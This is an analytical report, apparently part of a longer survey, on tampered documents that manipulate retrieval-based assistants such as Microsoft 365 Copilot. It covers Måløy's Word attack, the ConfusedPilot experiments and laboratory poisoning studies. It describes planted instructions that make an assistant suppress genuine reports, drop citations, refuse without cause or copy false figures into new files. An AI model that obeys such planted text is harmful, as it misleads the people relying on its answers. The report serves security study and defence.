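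Microsoft made two attempts to stop the attack in that time. On 3 April it introduced a new editing feature, Edit with Copilot. On 9 April Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked, but the same day he succeeded with new instructions that manipulated financial figures. This second version of the attack therefore seems to be the one that halved the figures. Microsoft opened a new case the next day.

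Microsoft made its second attempt at a fix on 14 July, when it upgraded the model behind the feature to GPT-5.5. A day later, Måløy used modified instructions to reproduce the attack, including the copying from file to file, on GPT-5.6, the newest model available. Because this was not the model Microsoft had just deployed, the result does not measure how well GPT-5.5 resisted the attack, but it suggests that moving to a newer model was not enough to solve the problem.

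Måløy states that the "class" of attack still worked on the day he published, meaning that some planted instructions could still produce the same kind of effect, although Microsoft had blocked his original wording. Microsoft's confirmation in March covers the behaviour he first reported, but the evidence for July comes from his own tests, which outsiders cannot repeat exactly because he withheld the planted text. He says the fixes failed because a model must read a text before it can detect whether the text is malicious.

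Måløy published before a full fix existed because he thought organisations could not reduce a risk they had not heard of. The Hacker News found no entry for the Word attack in the public vulnerability catalogues, where customers might have learned of it.

He advises customers to treat documents from outside as untrusted, review attachments before Copilot uses them, and check what it produces before sharing it. Hidden text complicates the second and third steps. Mynavi News' *Copilot悪用の新たなサイバー攻撃、Word文書からAIワーム拡散* (2026) suggests selecting the whole document, because the highlighting can reveal white words on a white page. This would not expose instructions that an attacker wrote as normal, visible sentences. Checking attachments also does not help with a file that Work IQ adds later from another folder, so a user would have to look at the sources Copilot used.

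### Limits of a proof of concept

A single success is enough to show that an attack is possible. In the Drive test, Martin and Yeung showed that a document called "Chopin" could affect the summary of a document about bananas, leaving open only how often this would happen. Similarly, the second Word session showed that an attack can continue after the attacker's file is removed.

Martin and Yeung show what Gemini returned but not how many times they tried, so the attack's success rate is unclear. An attack that works in 5 per cent of runs has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent runs (1 − 0.95²⁰). Researchers also revise their wording until something works, then publish that version. This is reasonable when the aim is to prove that a weakness exists, but the published example can make an unreliable attack look reliable.

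The Word result is stronger in this respect. It probably didn't come from one lucky run, because Microsoft confirmed the original behaviour and Måløy made the attack work again after each of two fixes. But he may have needed many attempts after each fix, and a real attacker who wants to change one particular report may get only one.

A proof of concept is also weak evidence of how often an assistant would read a tampered document in normal use. In the Slides test, Gemini was certain to read the open presentation, and the researchers who tested Drive and Word controlled both the files and the request. In a real company, this could happen far less often.

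Results may not carry over from one application to another, even when both use the Copilot name. Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (March 2026) reported on tests by the company Permiso Security, which used specially written emails instead of shared files. The outcome differed between Outlook's summaries, the Copilot pane in Outlook and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings application. Teams was the most susceptible. Copilot sometimes ignored the planted instructions and sometimes refused them, so a screenshot of one successful run would not have shown how much the results varied.

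One failed attack does not show that a product is safe, because it tests only one version of the attack on one version of the product. On 9 April, a tester who had only Måløy's original wording would have concluded that Microsoft had fixed the problem, but Måløy changed the instructions and succeeded the same day. Supporting a broader claim requires testing many other versions.

Microsoft has sold 30 million paid Copilot seats, according to Constantin. About that many people might eventually be exposed to a weakness in Copilot, but many of them may never draft a report from other documents, and Microsoft was still rolling out Edit with Copilot when Måløy published. Måløy did not report that criminals had used the attack.

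Harm is the hardest thing to infer from these tests, because the researchers knew that the summary and the figures were wrong and nobody relied on them. A finance director would probably notice that the company's revenue had fallen by half, and might throw the draft away. A change of 3 per cent in one region's costs would be much harder to spot and could still affect a decision. Måløy's test shows that Copilot could make the larger change without telling the user. To find out how often people would catch either change, researchers would have to give altered drafts to readers who did not know about the attack.

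## Timed experiments on Microsoft 365 Copilot

In 2024, RoyChowdhury and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin measured how soon a tampered document takes effect and how long its influence lasts after someone deletes it, two questions that the demonstrations in Slides, Drive and Word leave open. They used the product that Microsoft then called Copilot for Microsoft 365. Mohit Tiwari, who supervised the work, was also chief executive of Symmetry Systems, a data-security company. The team presented its attacks, under the name ConfusedPilot, at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024.

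### Alice's report and Eve's forgery

The fictional company in the researchers' example sells fleece jackets in a region called Whoville. Alice manages sales there, Eve is a saleswoman in her division, and Bob is the executive sales director, who decides whether the company expands or withdraws. Alice writes a report on the fourth quarter. Eve wants to undermine the Whoville business, so she writes another report with nearly the same title and shares it with Alice and Bob.

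| | Alice's report | Eve's report |
|---|---|---|
| **North** | $11.1 million, up 65% | $1.1 million, down 65% |
| **West** | $14.1 million, up 25% | $4.1 million, down 25% |
| **South** | $25.3 million, up 35% | $5.3 million, down 35% |
| **Sum of the three** | $50.5 million | $10.5 million |
| **Plan** | Expand into East Whoville | Close sales operations in Whoville |

Eve's first attempt uses only false content and fails, with Copilot presenting both reports. When Bob asks about jacket sales, Copilot first gives the losses and the closure from Eve's report, then adds that a document by Alice states the opposite. The researchers assume that the contradiction would make Bob suspicious. That is plausible, but nobody tested it with a person in Bob's role, and a director who read only the first few lines would have seen only Eve's version.

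This failed attempt serves as a control. In the next three attacks, Eve keeps the same false figures and adds planted instructions, so a change in Copilot's answer should come from the instructions.

### Suppressing the true report and the citation

In Attack 1, Eve adds a line to her report in which she claims it has priority over all other documents and tells the assistant not to use them. When asked the same question, Copilot then presents only her report. The line worked at the beginning, in the middle and at the end of the file.

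According to RoyChowdhury and colleagues, Copilot still retrieved Alice's report. Both files entered the context, but the model left Alice's out of its answer. Ranking the genuine report higher in the search would therefore not have helped Bob, because the search had already found it.

The researchers list three wordings for this attack: that the file outranks the others, that it holds the only correct data, or that it is the most recent. People honestly write something similar to the third when they replace an old report, and a user would often want Copilot to take it into account. None of the wordings mentions jackets or sales, so Eve could reuse them in a forged budget or project plan. By contrast, PoisonedRAG, a laboratory attack, uses text written for a particular question. Eve's file still has to match the subject of Bob's question closely enough for Copilot to retrieve it.

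In Attack 1, Copilot's answer includes a link to Eve's file, which Bob could follow to see who wrote the report. In Attack 2, Eve adds a request not to cite the document, giving privacy as the reason. Copilot then repeats her conclusions without linking to any source. Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* describes references as a way for users to trace information to its origin, so without them Bob loses his easiest way to check the answer.

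RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that this leaves Copilot either harmful or useless, because Bob must trust an answer he cannot verify or reject every answer that lacks a citation. He could also ask Copilot for its source or open the sales folder himself. But he would need a reason to do either, and he can't tell from the answer that a second report exists.

An investigator could also check Microsoft's audit records to see which files Copilot had used, but these records were not always complete. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a way to make Copilot use a SharePoint file without the record naming it, a flaw Microsoft has since fixed.

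### Turning a question into a refusal

In Attack 3, Eve labels her report as confidential and forbids sharing. Copilot responds to Bob's question by saying that its security policy prevents it from answering. It withholds Alice's report as well as Eve's, although nothing in Alice's is marked as confidential.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest that the label may trigger a filter that keeps sensitive material out of answers, or that the model may treat everything in its context as confidential once one document carries the label. Their test does not distinguish between these explanations, but in both, a safeguard meant to protect information blocks access to it.

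Bob will notice this attack at once, and it gives him no false figures. He can still look for the reports by hand, but that takes longer. The researchers suggest that the attack would do more harm in a company whose engineers rely on an assistant to search technical documents. An honest employee might cause the same problem by putting an ordinary confidentiality notice on a file, though the researchers do not report testing this.

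### Answers from deleted files

Copilot answers from its index, which is out of date from the moment someone deletes or edits a file until the software updates the index. In Attack 4, Eve deletes her forged report, and Copilot briefly keeps answering from the stored copy. The answer includes a link that leads to an error page.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how long Copilot kept using removed content by asking the same question repeatedly until the answer changed. They tested both false and genuine content, and compared deleting a whole file with cutting only the relevant text from it. They also tested whether Copilot would write the removed information into a new document.

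| Content removed | Still in chat answers for | Still in newly generated documents for |
|---|---|---|
| **False text, file kept** | 74.4 seconds | 38.8 seconds |
| **False file deleted** | 42.4 seconds | Copilot could not generate one |
| **Genuine text, file kept** | 183.4 seconds | 143.2 seconds |
| **Genuine file deleted** | 164.2 seconds | Copilot could not generate one |

Genuine content lasted more than twice as long as false content, and the researchers do not explain why. They give each time a margin of about 2 to 6 seconds but do not say what the margin represents or how many trials it is based on.

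A window of 42 to 74 seconds gives Eve little chance of deceiving Bob with a file she has already deleted. If Bob asks once, at a random moment in an eight-hour working day, the chance that he asks within a 74-second window is about a quarter of one per cent. Deletion is more useful to Eve for removing evidence after Bob has his answer. But she normally cannot see when he asks, so she would have to guess when it was safe to delete the file. An administrator may also be able to recover it from SharePoint's recycle bin.

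The researchers say that Bob could not identify the attacker from a dead link. Their printed example is less clear, because the text of the answer attributes the figures to Alice while the label on the dead link still names Eve. RoyChowdhury and colleagues also claim in their FAQ that the attack can make Copilot attribute false information to another employee. If that happened, it would harm Alice as well as Bob, since she would appear to have written the figures that misled him.

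Attack 5 exploits the same delay to expose confidential information and requires no tampering with documents. Suppose the owner of a confidential file shares it with the wrong person by mistake and withdraws access before that person opens it. The owner would normally think no harm had been done, but if Copilot indexed the file in the meantime, it might still reveal the contents to that person. A window of nearly three minutes matters more here than in Attack 4, because the person who wants the information also chooses when to ask.

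The timings do not quite test this scenario, because the researchers deleted the genuine content, whereas the owner in their story withdraws permission and keeps the file. If Copilot checks current permissions for every question, withdrawing access would work immediately, even with the text still in the index. If it relies on stored permissions, the window could be shorter or longer than the one for deletion.

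RoyChowdhury and colleagues present the stale index as a trade-off. Keeping it exactly up to date would take more computing and slow the answers, and they think some delay is acceptable where the documents are public or the answers are only advice. *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* reports much shorter delays in a small prototype (2026), which checked for changes every two seconds and took 0.9 seconds on average to index a new record. It held only a few dozen documents, so the figure does not apply to a company's SharePoint. Faster indexing would also help Eve at the start, because her forged report would become searchable sooner.

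Another approach would be to leave the index unchanged and check each passage when the assistant reads it. The ConfusedPilot paper notes that Copilot's final compliance check did not test whether information came from a deleted document. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) calls the missing property retrieval-time validity, meaning that a record is still current when it is read, and examines whether five agent memory systems check for it.

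Copilot has since gained a memory, which can keep an attacker's text for much longer than a stale index does. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein that contained a planted instruction. Copilot wrote the summary the user had requested, then asked whether it was helpful. Either a positive or a negative reply caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction, which affected later conversations. Deleting the document would not by itself have removed the stored instruction. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers a chain of Copilot flaws, some involving memory, that Microsoft has patched.

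### False answers in new documents

Bob may copy Copilot's answer into a planning memo. The false figures then exist in two files, and the second has a senior author with no reason to deceive anyone. When a colleague asks about jacket sales, Copilot can retrieve Bob's memo, and the colleague may use the answer in another document. Eve can delete her original once Bob has saved his copy.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a cascading attack. They report combining Attack 1 with Attack 4, so that Copilot first answered only from the forged report and then used that information after it was deleted. They do not say how many documents the false figures reached, and the coworkers in their longer chain are hypothetical.

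This kind of spread can outlast the short windows in the deletion test. Copilot would not generate a new document from Eve's report once she had deleted it, but Bob's memo is a separate file with its own entry in the index, and it stays there until somebody corrects or deletes it. Someone cleaning up would miss the memo if they searched only for files owned by Eve.

Bob's copy would be weaker than Eve's original because he would save Copilot's answer, which contains the false figures but not the line that suppressed Alice's report. After Eve's file has left the index, a colleague's question might retrieve both Bob's memo and Alice's report, and Copilot might show the conflict, as it did in the failed attempt. The paper suggests that Attack 2 could hide the link to the new document too, but a planted instruction would still have to reach the context, either from Eve's file or from a copy that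 had preserved it. The Word attack that Måløy published in 2026 overcame this limit by telling Copilot to copy the instructions along with the altered figures.

A colleague who notices the conflict may also judge it differently than in the first attempt, when a saleswoman's report contradicted her manager's. Now the executive sales director's memo contradicts the regional manager's report, and readers may believe the director. The repeated figures could look like independent confirmation even though they all came from Eve.

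### How the researchers timed the attacks

RoyChowdhury and colleagues stored the test documents in SharePoint and managed access to them there. They filled the drive with text from HotpotQA, a public collection of questions and Wikipedia passages that researchers use to test question answering. Their procedure allowed for 500 folders of 1,000 files each. They added between 100 and 500 genuine documents on the topic of the attack, and tampered documents equal to 1 or 10 per cent of that number.

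They then repeated the same question and recorded when the answer changed. The delay runs from the creation of the tampered document to that moment. These are the results for the smallest and largest sets of genuine documents, in seconds:

| Attack | 100 genuine, 1 tampered | 100 genuine, 10 tampered | 500 genuine, 5 tampered | 500 genuine, 50 tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: suppress other sources** | 74 | 84 | 336 | 406 |
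| **2: remove the citation** | 213 | 262 | 623 | 687 |
| **3: cause a refusal** | 284 | 374 | 672 | 712 |
| **2, with Attack 1 already in place** | 38 | 43 | 87 | 107 |
| **3, with Attack 1 already in place** | 57 | 62 | 104 | 138 |

All the delays are under 12 minutes, which would hardly matter to an attacker who saves a forged report the evening before a meeting. In the settings shown here, Attack 1 took effect within seven minutes, so an insider could even respond to events from earlier the same day.

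The delay grew with the number of genuine documents on the topic. With tampered documents at 1 per cent, increasing the genuine files from 100 to 500 raised the delay for Attack 1 from 74 to 336 seconds. Among 500 genuine files, the delay was 70 seconds longer with 50 tampered documents than with five. The researchers attribute both effects to the extra work of indexing and retrieving more files.

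If indexing is the cause, the result may depend on when the genuine files were added. The researchers added them to the drive for the experiment and do not say whether they waited for Copilot to index them all before adding the tampered ones. In a company where 500 sales reports have been in the index for months, those reports might not delay the indexing of one new file.

Another test varied how many of the genuine documents the attacker could open. With 500 genuine documents and five tampered ones, Attack 1 took 336 seconds when the attacker could open all the genuine documents and 587 seconds when the attacker could open only half. With 50 tampered documents, the time rose from 406 to 615 seconds. Attacks 2 and 3, which followed Attack 1, also took longer when the attacker could open only half, usually about twice as long.

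The extra delay is hard to explain, because Bob's assistant searches the files that Bob can open, and Eve's permissions should not affect that. The paper gives no mechanism. Changing the permissions on 250 files might have made the software process them again, in which case the test setup caused the delay. When Eve, the insider, could not read half the competing documents, the attack took a few minutes longer but still worked.

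### Delay and success rate

A delay measures only when an attack first worked, not how often it worked afterwards. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give no success rate for any of the five attacks and do not state how many runs each delay is based on. They list several wordings for each of the first three attacks but do not compare them.

The delays may even conceal differences in success rate. A file should take about as long to index whichever instruction it contains, yet among 100 genuine files with one tampered document, Attack 1 took 74 seconds and Attack 2 took 213. One possible reason is that Copilot often ignored the second instruction, so the researchers had to ask more times before they saw it work. If the text becomes searchable after *T* seconds, the researchers ask every *d* seconds, and Copilot follows the instruction with probability *p* each time, the average delay is roughly

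*T* + *d*/*p*

Suppose *T* is 60 seconds and *d* is 15 seconds. An attack that works nine times in ten would then have an average delay of about 77 seconds, and one that works one time in ten would have an average delay of 210 seconds. These delays come from invented values, but they are close to the measured ones. This does not establish that Attack 2 was unreliable, but the published figures cannot rule it out. An attack that works one time in ten would pose a much smaller threat to Bob, who asks only once.

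The timing of the combined attacks is also puzzling. With one tampered document among 100 genuine ones, Attack 1 took 74 seconds and Attack 2 then took 38, for a total of 112 seconds, about half the time Attack 2 took alone. Perhaps Copilot registered an edit to an indexed file faster than a new file, or perhaps the first instruction made it more likely to follow the second. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would need to record when the file became searchable and then count successes over many questions.

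The paper's sample answers for the failed attempt and Attacks 1, 2 and 4 are supposedly drawn from Eve's report, but they all combine Alice's dollar amounts with Eve's percentages. For example, sales in the north appear as $11.1 million, down 65 per cent, which implies third-quarter sales of about $31.7 million. Alice's report implies $6.7 million and Eve's $3.1 million. In the failed attempt, the numbered links are also swapped, so the number after Eve's claims leads to Alice's report.

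The researchers may have typed these answers as illustrations and made copying errors. If so, the examples explain the attacks but are not evidence of what Copilot wrote. If Copilot did produce them, Attack 1 did not fully suppress Alice's report, because her revenue figures were still in the answer. Bob would then have seen healthy revenue beside a plan to close the business, which might have made him suspicious. Screenshots or logs of the original answers would show whether Copilot produced them.

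The claims that accompanied the paper are broader than its measurements. People at Symmetry Systems who supported RoyChowdhury and colleagues said in an article for the company that the attack affected all major RAG systems. The FAQ mentions systems that use Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI's models. But the paper has timings only for Copilot as it was in 2024. The sales example shows that a single planted line could change which of two conflicting reports Copilot presented, but not how often this would happen across different questions, wordings and companies.

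### Microsoft's response

Symmetry's article says that Microsoft initiated contact with the team after the DEF CON talk, but doesn't report what Microsoft said. The Stack asked Microsoft for comment and printed no reply. Montalbano's *ConfusedPilot Attack Can Manipulate RAG-Based AI Systems*, published in Dark Reading, reported that Microsoft had not immediately responded.

Montalbano also credits Microsoft with helping to devise "practical mitigation strategies". Symmetry's article uses the same phrase for the researchers' own advice, so the credit is not good evidence that Microsoft changed anything. Microsoft appears to have made no public statement about a fix for ConfusedPilot. By contrast, when another company found a way to steal data through Copilot, Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had updated the product and that customers did not need to act.

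Outside specialists mostly accepted the findings. Peter Garraghan, a computer scientist at Lancaster University who also runs the security company Mindgard, told The Stack that such systems are easy to influence because they mix data and instructions, and that caching makes this worse. David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro recommended a closed collection of documents that internal users cannot freely change. This would keep Eve's report out but also remove much of the reason for having an assistant that reads the files colleagues are working on.

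No independent team appears to have repeated the timings, and Microsoft has since changed Copilot's models and how it finds files. If Copilot's own searches follow the indexing schedule that Microsoft now documents for developers, a new forged report could take hours to appear in them, but an insider's changes to an existing report would appear without that delay.

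## Laboratory studies of false content without instructions

Eve's forged sales report failed when it contained only false figures, because Copilot also presented Alice's genuine report. In laboratory tests, false statements with no instruction to the model have succeeded far more often. For these tests, researchers build their own question-answering systems on public collections of text, so they can repeat an attack over hundreds of questions and count the wrong answers.

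*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern that most later studies follow. The peer-reviewed version appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

### The retrieval and generation conditions

The attacker in PoisonedRAG chooses a question and a wrong answer for the system to give. In one example, the question is who heads OpenAI and the chosen answer is Tim Cook. The attacker then adds a few texts to the collection, but cannot read the genuine texts or query the model. In the black-box setting, the harder of the two tested, the attacker also knows nothing about the search software.

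Let *D* be the genuine texts and Γ the planted ones. For a question *Q*, the software retrieves the *k* passages most similar to it from both sets together, written *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ Γ). A planted text *P* must meet a retrieval condition, which is that it appears among those passages:

*P* ∈ *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ Γ)

It must also meet a generation condition, which is that the model gives the attacker's answer *R* when *P* is the only passage it reads:

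LLM(*Q*; *P*) = *R*

The generation condition tests the text on its own. Zou and colleagues expect a text that passes this test to be more persuasive among other passages too, but passing does not guarantee success there. The attacker's overall aim is to maximise the attack success rate, which for *M* target questions is

(1/*M*) Σ 𝟙[LLM(*Qᵢ*; *E*(*Qᵢ*; *D* ∪ Γ)) = *Rᵢ*]

where 𝟙 is 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise.

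The two conditions can conflict. For example, a text that only repeats the question matches it perfectly but contains no answer. The researchers therefore build each planted text *P* by joining two parts, *S* and *I*, end to end. *I* is a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that states the wrong answer as fact. If a model that reads only *I* does not give the wrong answer, GPT-4 writes another version. Getting a version that worked took between one and three attempts on average.

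*S* makes the text easy to find. In the black-box setting it is simply the target question. An attacker who has a copy of the search software can instead adjust the words of *S* by computation until the similarity score is as high as possible:

*S* = argmax Sim(*f*_Q(*Q*), *f*_T(*S*′ ⊕ *I*))

Here *f*_Q and *f*_T turn the question and the text into embeddings, and the computation goes through different versions *S*′. Using the extra knowledge made little difference to the attack and often left strings of garbled words in the text.

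Zou and colleagues also planted each part separately. These are the results for Natural Questions, a public set of questions with passages from Wikipedia:

| Planted text | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Question only** | 100% | 3% |
| **False passage only** | 48% | 69% |
| **Both parts** | 96% | 97% |

The success rate in the middle row can exceed the share retrieved because the researchers planted five texts per question, and an attack could succeed without all five being retrieved. On HotpotQA, the collection that RoyChowdhury and colleagues used as filler in their Copilot tests, the false passage succeeded every time without the question added at the start. A forged report that stays on its subject may not need special wording to be retrieved.

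### Five texts among millions

The main experiments used 100 questions from each of three collections. The third, MS-MARCO, consists of web documents gathered through Microsoft's Bing search engine. For each question, the researchers planted five texts and the software retrieved five passages. The table gives the black-box results.

| Collection | Genuine texts | Correct answers without an attack | Retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate across eight models |
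|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions** | 2,681,468 | 70% | 96% | 88–97% |
| **HotpotQA** | 5,233,329 | 80% | 100% | 93–99% |
| **MS-MARCO** | 8,841,823 | 83% | 89% | 89–96% |

For each question, Natural Questions contained one planted text for about every 536,000 genuine ones. However, the model received only the five passages that retrieval selected, and nearly all of them were false. Bob would be in the same position if he could find only Eve's report. The size of the collection alone did not prevent the attack in a further test either. The attack succeeded for 94 to 100 per cent of questions when the collection was a copy of English Wikipedia split into 21 million texts.

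The attack succeeded less often against an agent that could search several times before answering, at rates of 72, 58 and 52 per cent on the three sets of questions. The agent wrote its own search terms, which may have matched the planted texts less closely. Rewording the user's questions lowered the original success rates only to between 79 and 93 per cent, so an attacker does not need to guess the exact wording.

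The counting method probably overstates the attack's success rate. Zou and colleagues recorded a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply. When they checked GPT-4's replies to Natural Questions by hand, the rate dropped from 97 to 92 per cent. In one reply that had been counted as a success, GPT-4 said the false answer was true "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. A reply that set out both sides of a disagreement would also count as a success, and so would Copilot's answer in Eve's failed attempt. The model had been told to answer concisely, which left it little room to mention a disagreement.

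### One false passage, then three

The case where the search also returns genuine passages is closer to the situation in an office. Suppose the sales director asks for the North region's fourth-quarter sales and the software retrieves five passages, each with a figure. In one version only Eve's report is false, and in the other she has also altered the planning memo and the slides. The dates and the three extra documents are invented for this example.

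| Passage | Date | One false passage | Three false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's report** | 8 January | $11.1 million | $11.1 million |
| **Finance summary** | 10 January | $11.1 million | $11.1 million |
| **Planning memo** | 12 January | $11.1 million | $1.1 million |
| **Slides** | 15 January | $11.1 million | $1.1 million |
| **Eve's report** | 20 January | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
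| *Answer by majority* | | $11.1 million | $1.1 million |
| *Answer by latest date* | | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |

A majority rule protects the director until Eve's passages outnumber the truthful ones. A rule that favors the newest document fails immediately, because a forger usually writes after seeing the genuine report and can save the forged file again if the genuine one is updated. This rule would help only if the finance department issued a correction after Eve's last edit.

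Language models follow neither rule strictly. Zou and colleagues varied the number of false passages among the five that the model read. Depending on the collection, the attack succeeded for 44 to 54 per cent of questions with one false passage, 78 to 84 per cent with three, and 99 or 100 per cent with five. If the model had always chosen the answer given by most passages, and every other passage had given the right answer, the attack would never have succeeded with one false passage.

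Often, though, the other passages did not give the right answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked the top five passages for 50 Natural Questions queries without an attack, and for most queries fewer than three were relevant. A single false passage may therefore have competed with one or two correct passages rather than four. The result for one false passage does not show that models ignore a majority of correct passages, since many of the questions may not have had one.

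### Attacks with a single document

Later researchers tried to change the answer with only one planted text per question, which is easier for the attacker and harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues first restricted PoisonedRAG to a single text. On Natural Questions, the software still retrieved the text 99 per cent of the time, but it changed the answers of four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, in only 52 to 69 per cent of cases.

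Their own attack, CorruptRAG, plants a text stating that documents with the correct answer are out of date and that the latest data support the attacker's answer. With one such text, the success rate was between 84 and 98 per cent across the same four models and three collections. The software retrieved these texts about as often as the PoisonedRAG ones, so the improvement came from their greater effect on the model's answer once retrieved. The success rate was similar when the software retrieved 30 passages instead of five.

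CorruptRAG is a borderline case between false content and a planted instruction, because its text contains guidance for any reader, human or machine, on how to treat the other documents, but no commands to the model.

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a planted document that links every element of the question in one chain of evidence, then adds a suitable institution's endorsement and a recent date to make the claim look authoritative and current. With the full collections in place, the attack's average success rate across six models was 87.0 per cent on HotpotQA, 81.5 per cent on MS-MARCO and 77.8 per cent on Natural Questions. The chain of evidence alone beat earlier attacks by 10.2 to 18.8 per cent, and the complete document beat them by 21.7 to 46.5 per cent. The endorsement and date probably account for part of the complete document's advantage over the chain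 alone, but it also repeats the false claim more often.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) write a document in which they first acknowledge the accepted answer, then invent events that overturned it and name several authorities that now agree on a new one. Their example is a false report that newly catalogued studio contracts have corrected earlier cast lists, which credited the wrong actor with a part. The attack's success rate was 86 to 91 per cent on Natural Questions, 74 to 80 per cent on HotpotQA and 61 to 63 per cent on MS-MARCO. In every case, this equalled the rate of the best earlier single-document attack or exceeded it by up to 11 percentage points.

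Those figures come from much smaller collections than the dataset names suggest. Lu and colleagues indexed between 115 and 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA, so each of the 100 questions had only one or two genuine passages. They indexed 9,139 for MS-MARCO, where the attack did worst. The four victim models were also small, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

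Two other papers show that retrieval can still be an obstacle for an attacker. In *CiteShade* (2026), researchers added false documents to a collection of about 500. Single-sentence texts reached the top five results in only 26 to 39 per cent of cases, whereas fuller documents written by a language model did so in 97 per cent. The genuine evidence typically stayed in first place, so the model would usually have had both versions to read. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026) reports that inserting false passages alone did not succeed reliably, especially on MS-MARCO, where the search found fewer of them. The paper's proposed attack alters the search component itself, which someone who can only edit a shared file cannot do.

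### Which source the model believes

CorruptRAG's high success rate suggests that models give weight to a claim of being newer. But the planted text also calls the correct answer wrong, so it is less clear that models would choose the newer of two files by date alone. Preferring recent sources is often sensible. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a search that returns two recommendations for daily vitamin D, 400 units from 2010 and 600 to 800 units from 2020. Neither document is forged, and most users would want the later figure.

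*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested how a statement's source affects which of two conflicting statements a model prefers. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because models also tend to favour a statement for its position in the text. Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individual people and social media users. Every model preferred a statement with a named source to one without.

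Models may or may not rank departments and job titles the way they rank governments and newspapers. If they do, an assistant could favor a report that names the finance department over one from a saleswoman, and an attacker could exploit this by typing the department's name into the file. An assistant that also receives the name of the file's real owner could detect the false attribution.

Length seems to matter less, at least for short passages. Zou and colleagues varied the length of the false passage and found similar success rates throughout. They did not test a long false document against a short genuine one, so their result is weak evidence on whether an assistant would believe a 40-page forgery over a one-page memo.

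A model can also respond to a conflict by reporting it. *ConflictRAG* warns that a conventional system joins the retrieved documents and may answer inconsistently without mentioning the disagreement. Whether a model reports a conflict could depend on what the user or vendor asks for. *ConflictScore* (2026) uses one prompt that requests a concise report from a set of documents and another that tells the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicting views. It also includes a multiple-choice test in which the model may reply only with a letter and so cannot include a warning.

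Conflicting sources can make a model's answers worse even when it does not adopt the wrong source outright. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) took questions from Australian consumer leaflets about medicines and supplied research abstracts from different years. The conflicts came from changes in the medical literature over time, not from an attacker. Contradictions between very similar abstracts made the answers less consistent and less accurate.

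The attack studies do not show how often a current office assistant would warn its user about a conflict. They used older or smaller models than the GPT-5.6 model in Måløy's July 2026 test of Word, and they measured whether the false answer appeared, not whether the assistant warned the user.

### Why false content is hard to detect

Software can search a file for planted commands, but this does not detect false content that contains none. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to look for attacks in the texts. It detected 95 per cent of those with an explicit instruction and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine texts. When tested against CorruptRAG, it flagged 10 per cent of the false texts and 20 per cent of the genuine ones.

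Measures of writing quality do no better. Zou and colleagues tried perplexity, a score for how poorly a language model predicts a text, expecting planted texts to read oddly. But GPT-4 had written the false passages, and they read as smoothly as the genuine ones. Any threshold strict enough to catch most of the planted texts also rejected a large share of the collection.

An honest mistake can produce the same document as tampering. If Alice leaves out one digit when she types $11.1 million, her report gives Eve's figure of $1.1 million, and no examination of the wording could tell the two apart. Software could notice that the report conflicts with another file, but companies have many files that conflict for innocent reasons, such as being drafts or forecasts or using different currencies. A provenance label would show who wrote each version, but not which version was right.

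The attack also has few side effects that coworkers might notice. Zou and colleagues tested a collection containing planted texts with 1,000 unrelated questions. The black-box texts were retrieved for 0.3 per cent of the questions and changed none of the answers. Someone asking about the West region would likewise probably not notice a forged figure for the North.

### Public questions and company files

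Zou and colleagues chose questions with one short, factual answer from public collections so that they could check the AI's answers. Office users more often want a summary or a draft, where a false figure may be one detail among many. Researchers also know in advance what the user will ask, which a real attacker usually has to guess.

Questions about public facts are harder to attack than questions about private ones because large models learned many public facts from Wikipedia during training and sometimes rely on them despite false retrieved texts. Zou and colleagues describe a chemistry question for which GPT-3.5 gave the correct name of an ion even though all the retrieved texts were false, partly because a planted text mentioned that name. Chang and colleagues added institutions and dates partly to overcome this prior knowledge. No model learned the North region's fourth-quarter sales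 in training, so a forged sales report would not conflict with anything the model learned.

The number of files that contain the true figure may matter more. If *t* genuine passages give it and *f* false ones contradict them, a majority rule picks the false figure when *f* > *t*. A popular fact can appear in several Wikipedia articles, but a contract's renewal date may appear only in the contract. In that case, one forged file produces a tie and a second gives the false date a majority. The small Natural Questions collection in *ToxicRAG*, with little more than one genuine passage per question, is closer to the contract example than the full collection of 2.7 million texts, although its passages still come from an encyclopaedia.

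Other company figures appear in many places. A quarterly total might be in the accounts, a board presentation and a dozen emails, and people who know roughly what it is will read the assistant's answer. An attacker would have to outnumber the genuine copies or discredit them, as CorruptRAG does. Edit permission gives an attacker an easier option, which these studies don't cover because their attackers can add documents but cannot change existing ones. If someone alters the only file containing a figure, no genuine passage competes with the false one, and the assistant has no conflict to report.

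## Benchmark tests of agents working in shared folders

In most laboratory studies of false content, search software retrieves a few passages and the model uses them to answer one question. An agent working on a task in a shared folder instead lists the files and chooses which to open or search, so its choices determine whether it reads a tampered document. It may take dozens of steps before it delivers a memo or a valuation.

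Researchers study document tampering with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks and attacks that they can run on many models under the same conditions. The most complete test in shared folders is APEX-Harm, by Yang and colleagues, who ran 12 models on 180 attack cases each. Earlier benchmarks mostly put the planted text where the agent was sure to find it.

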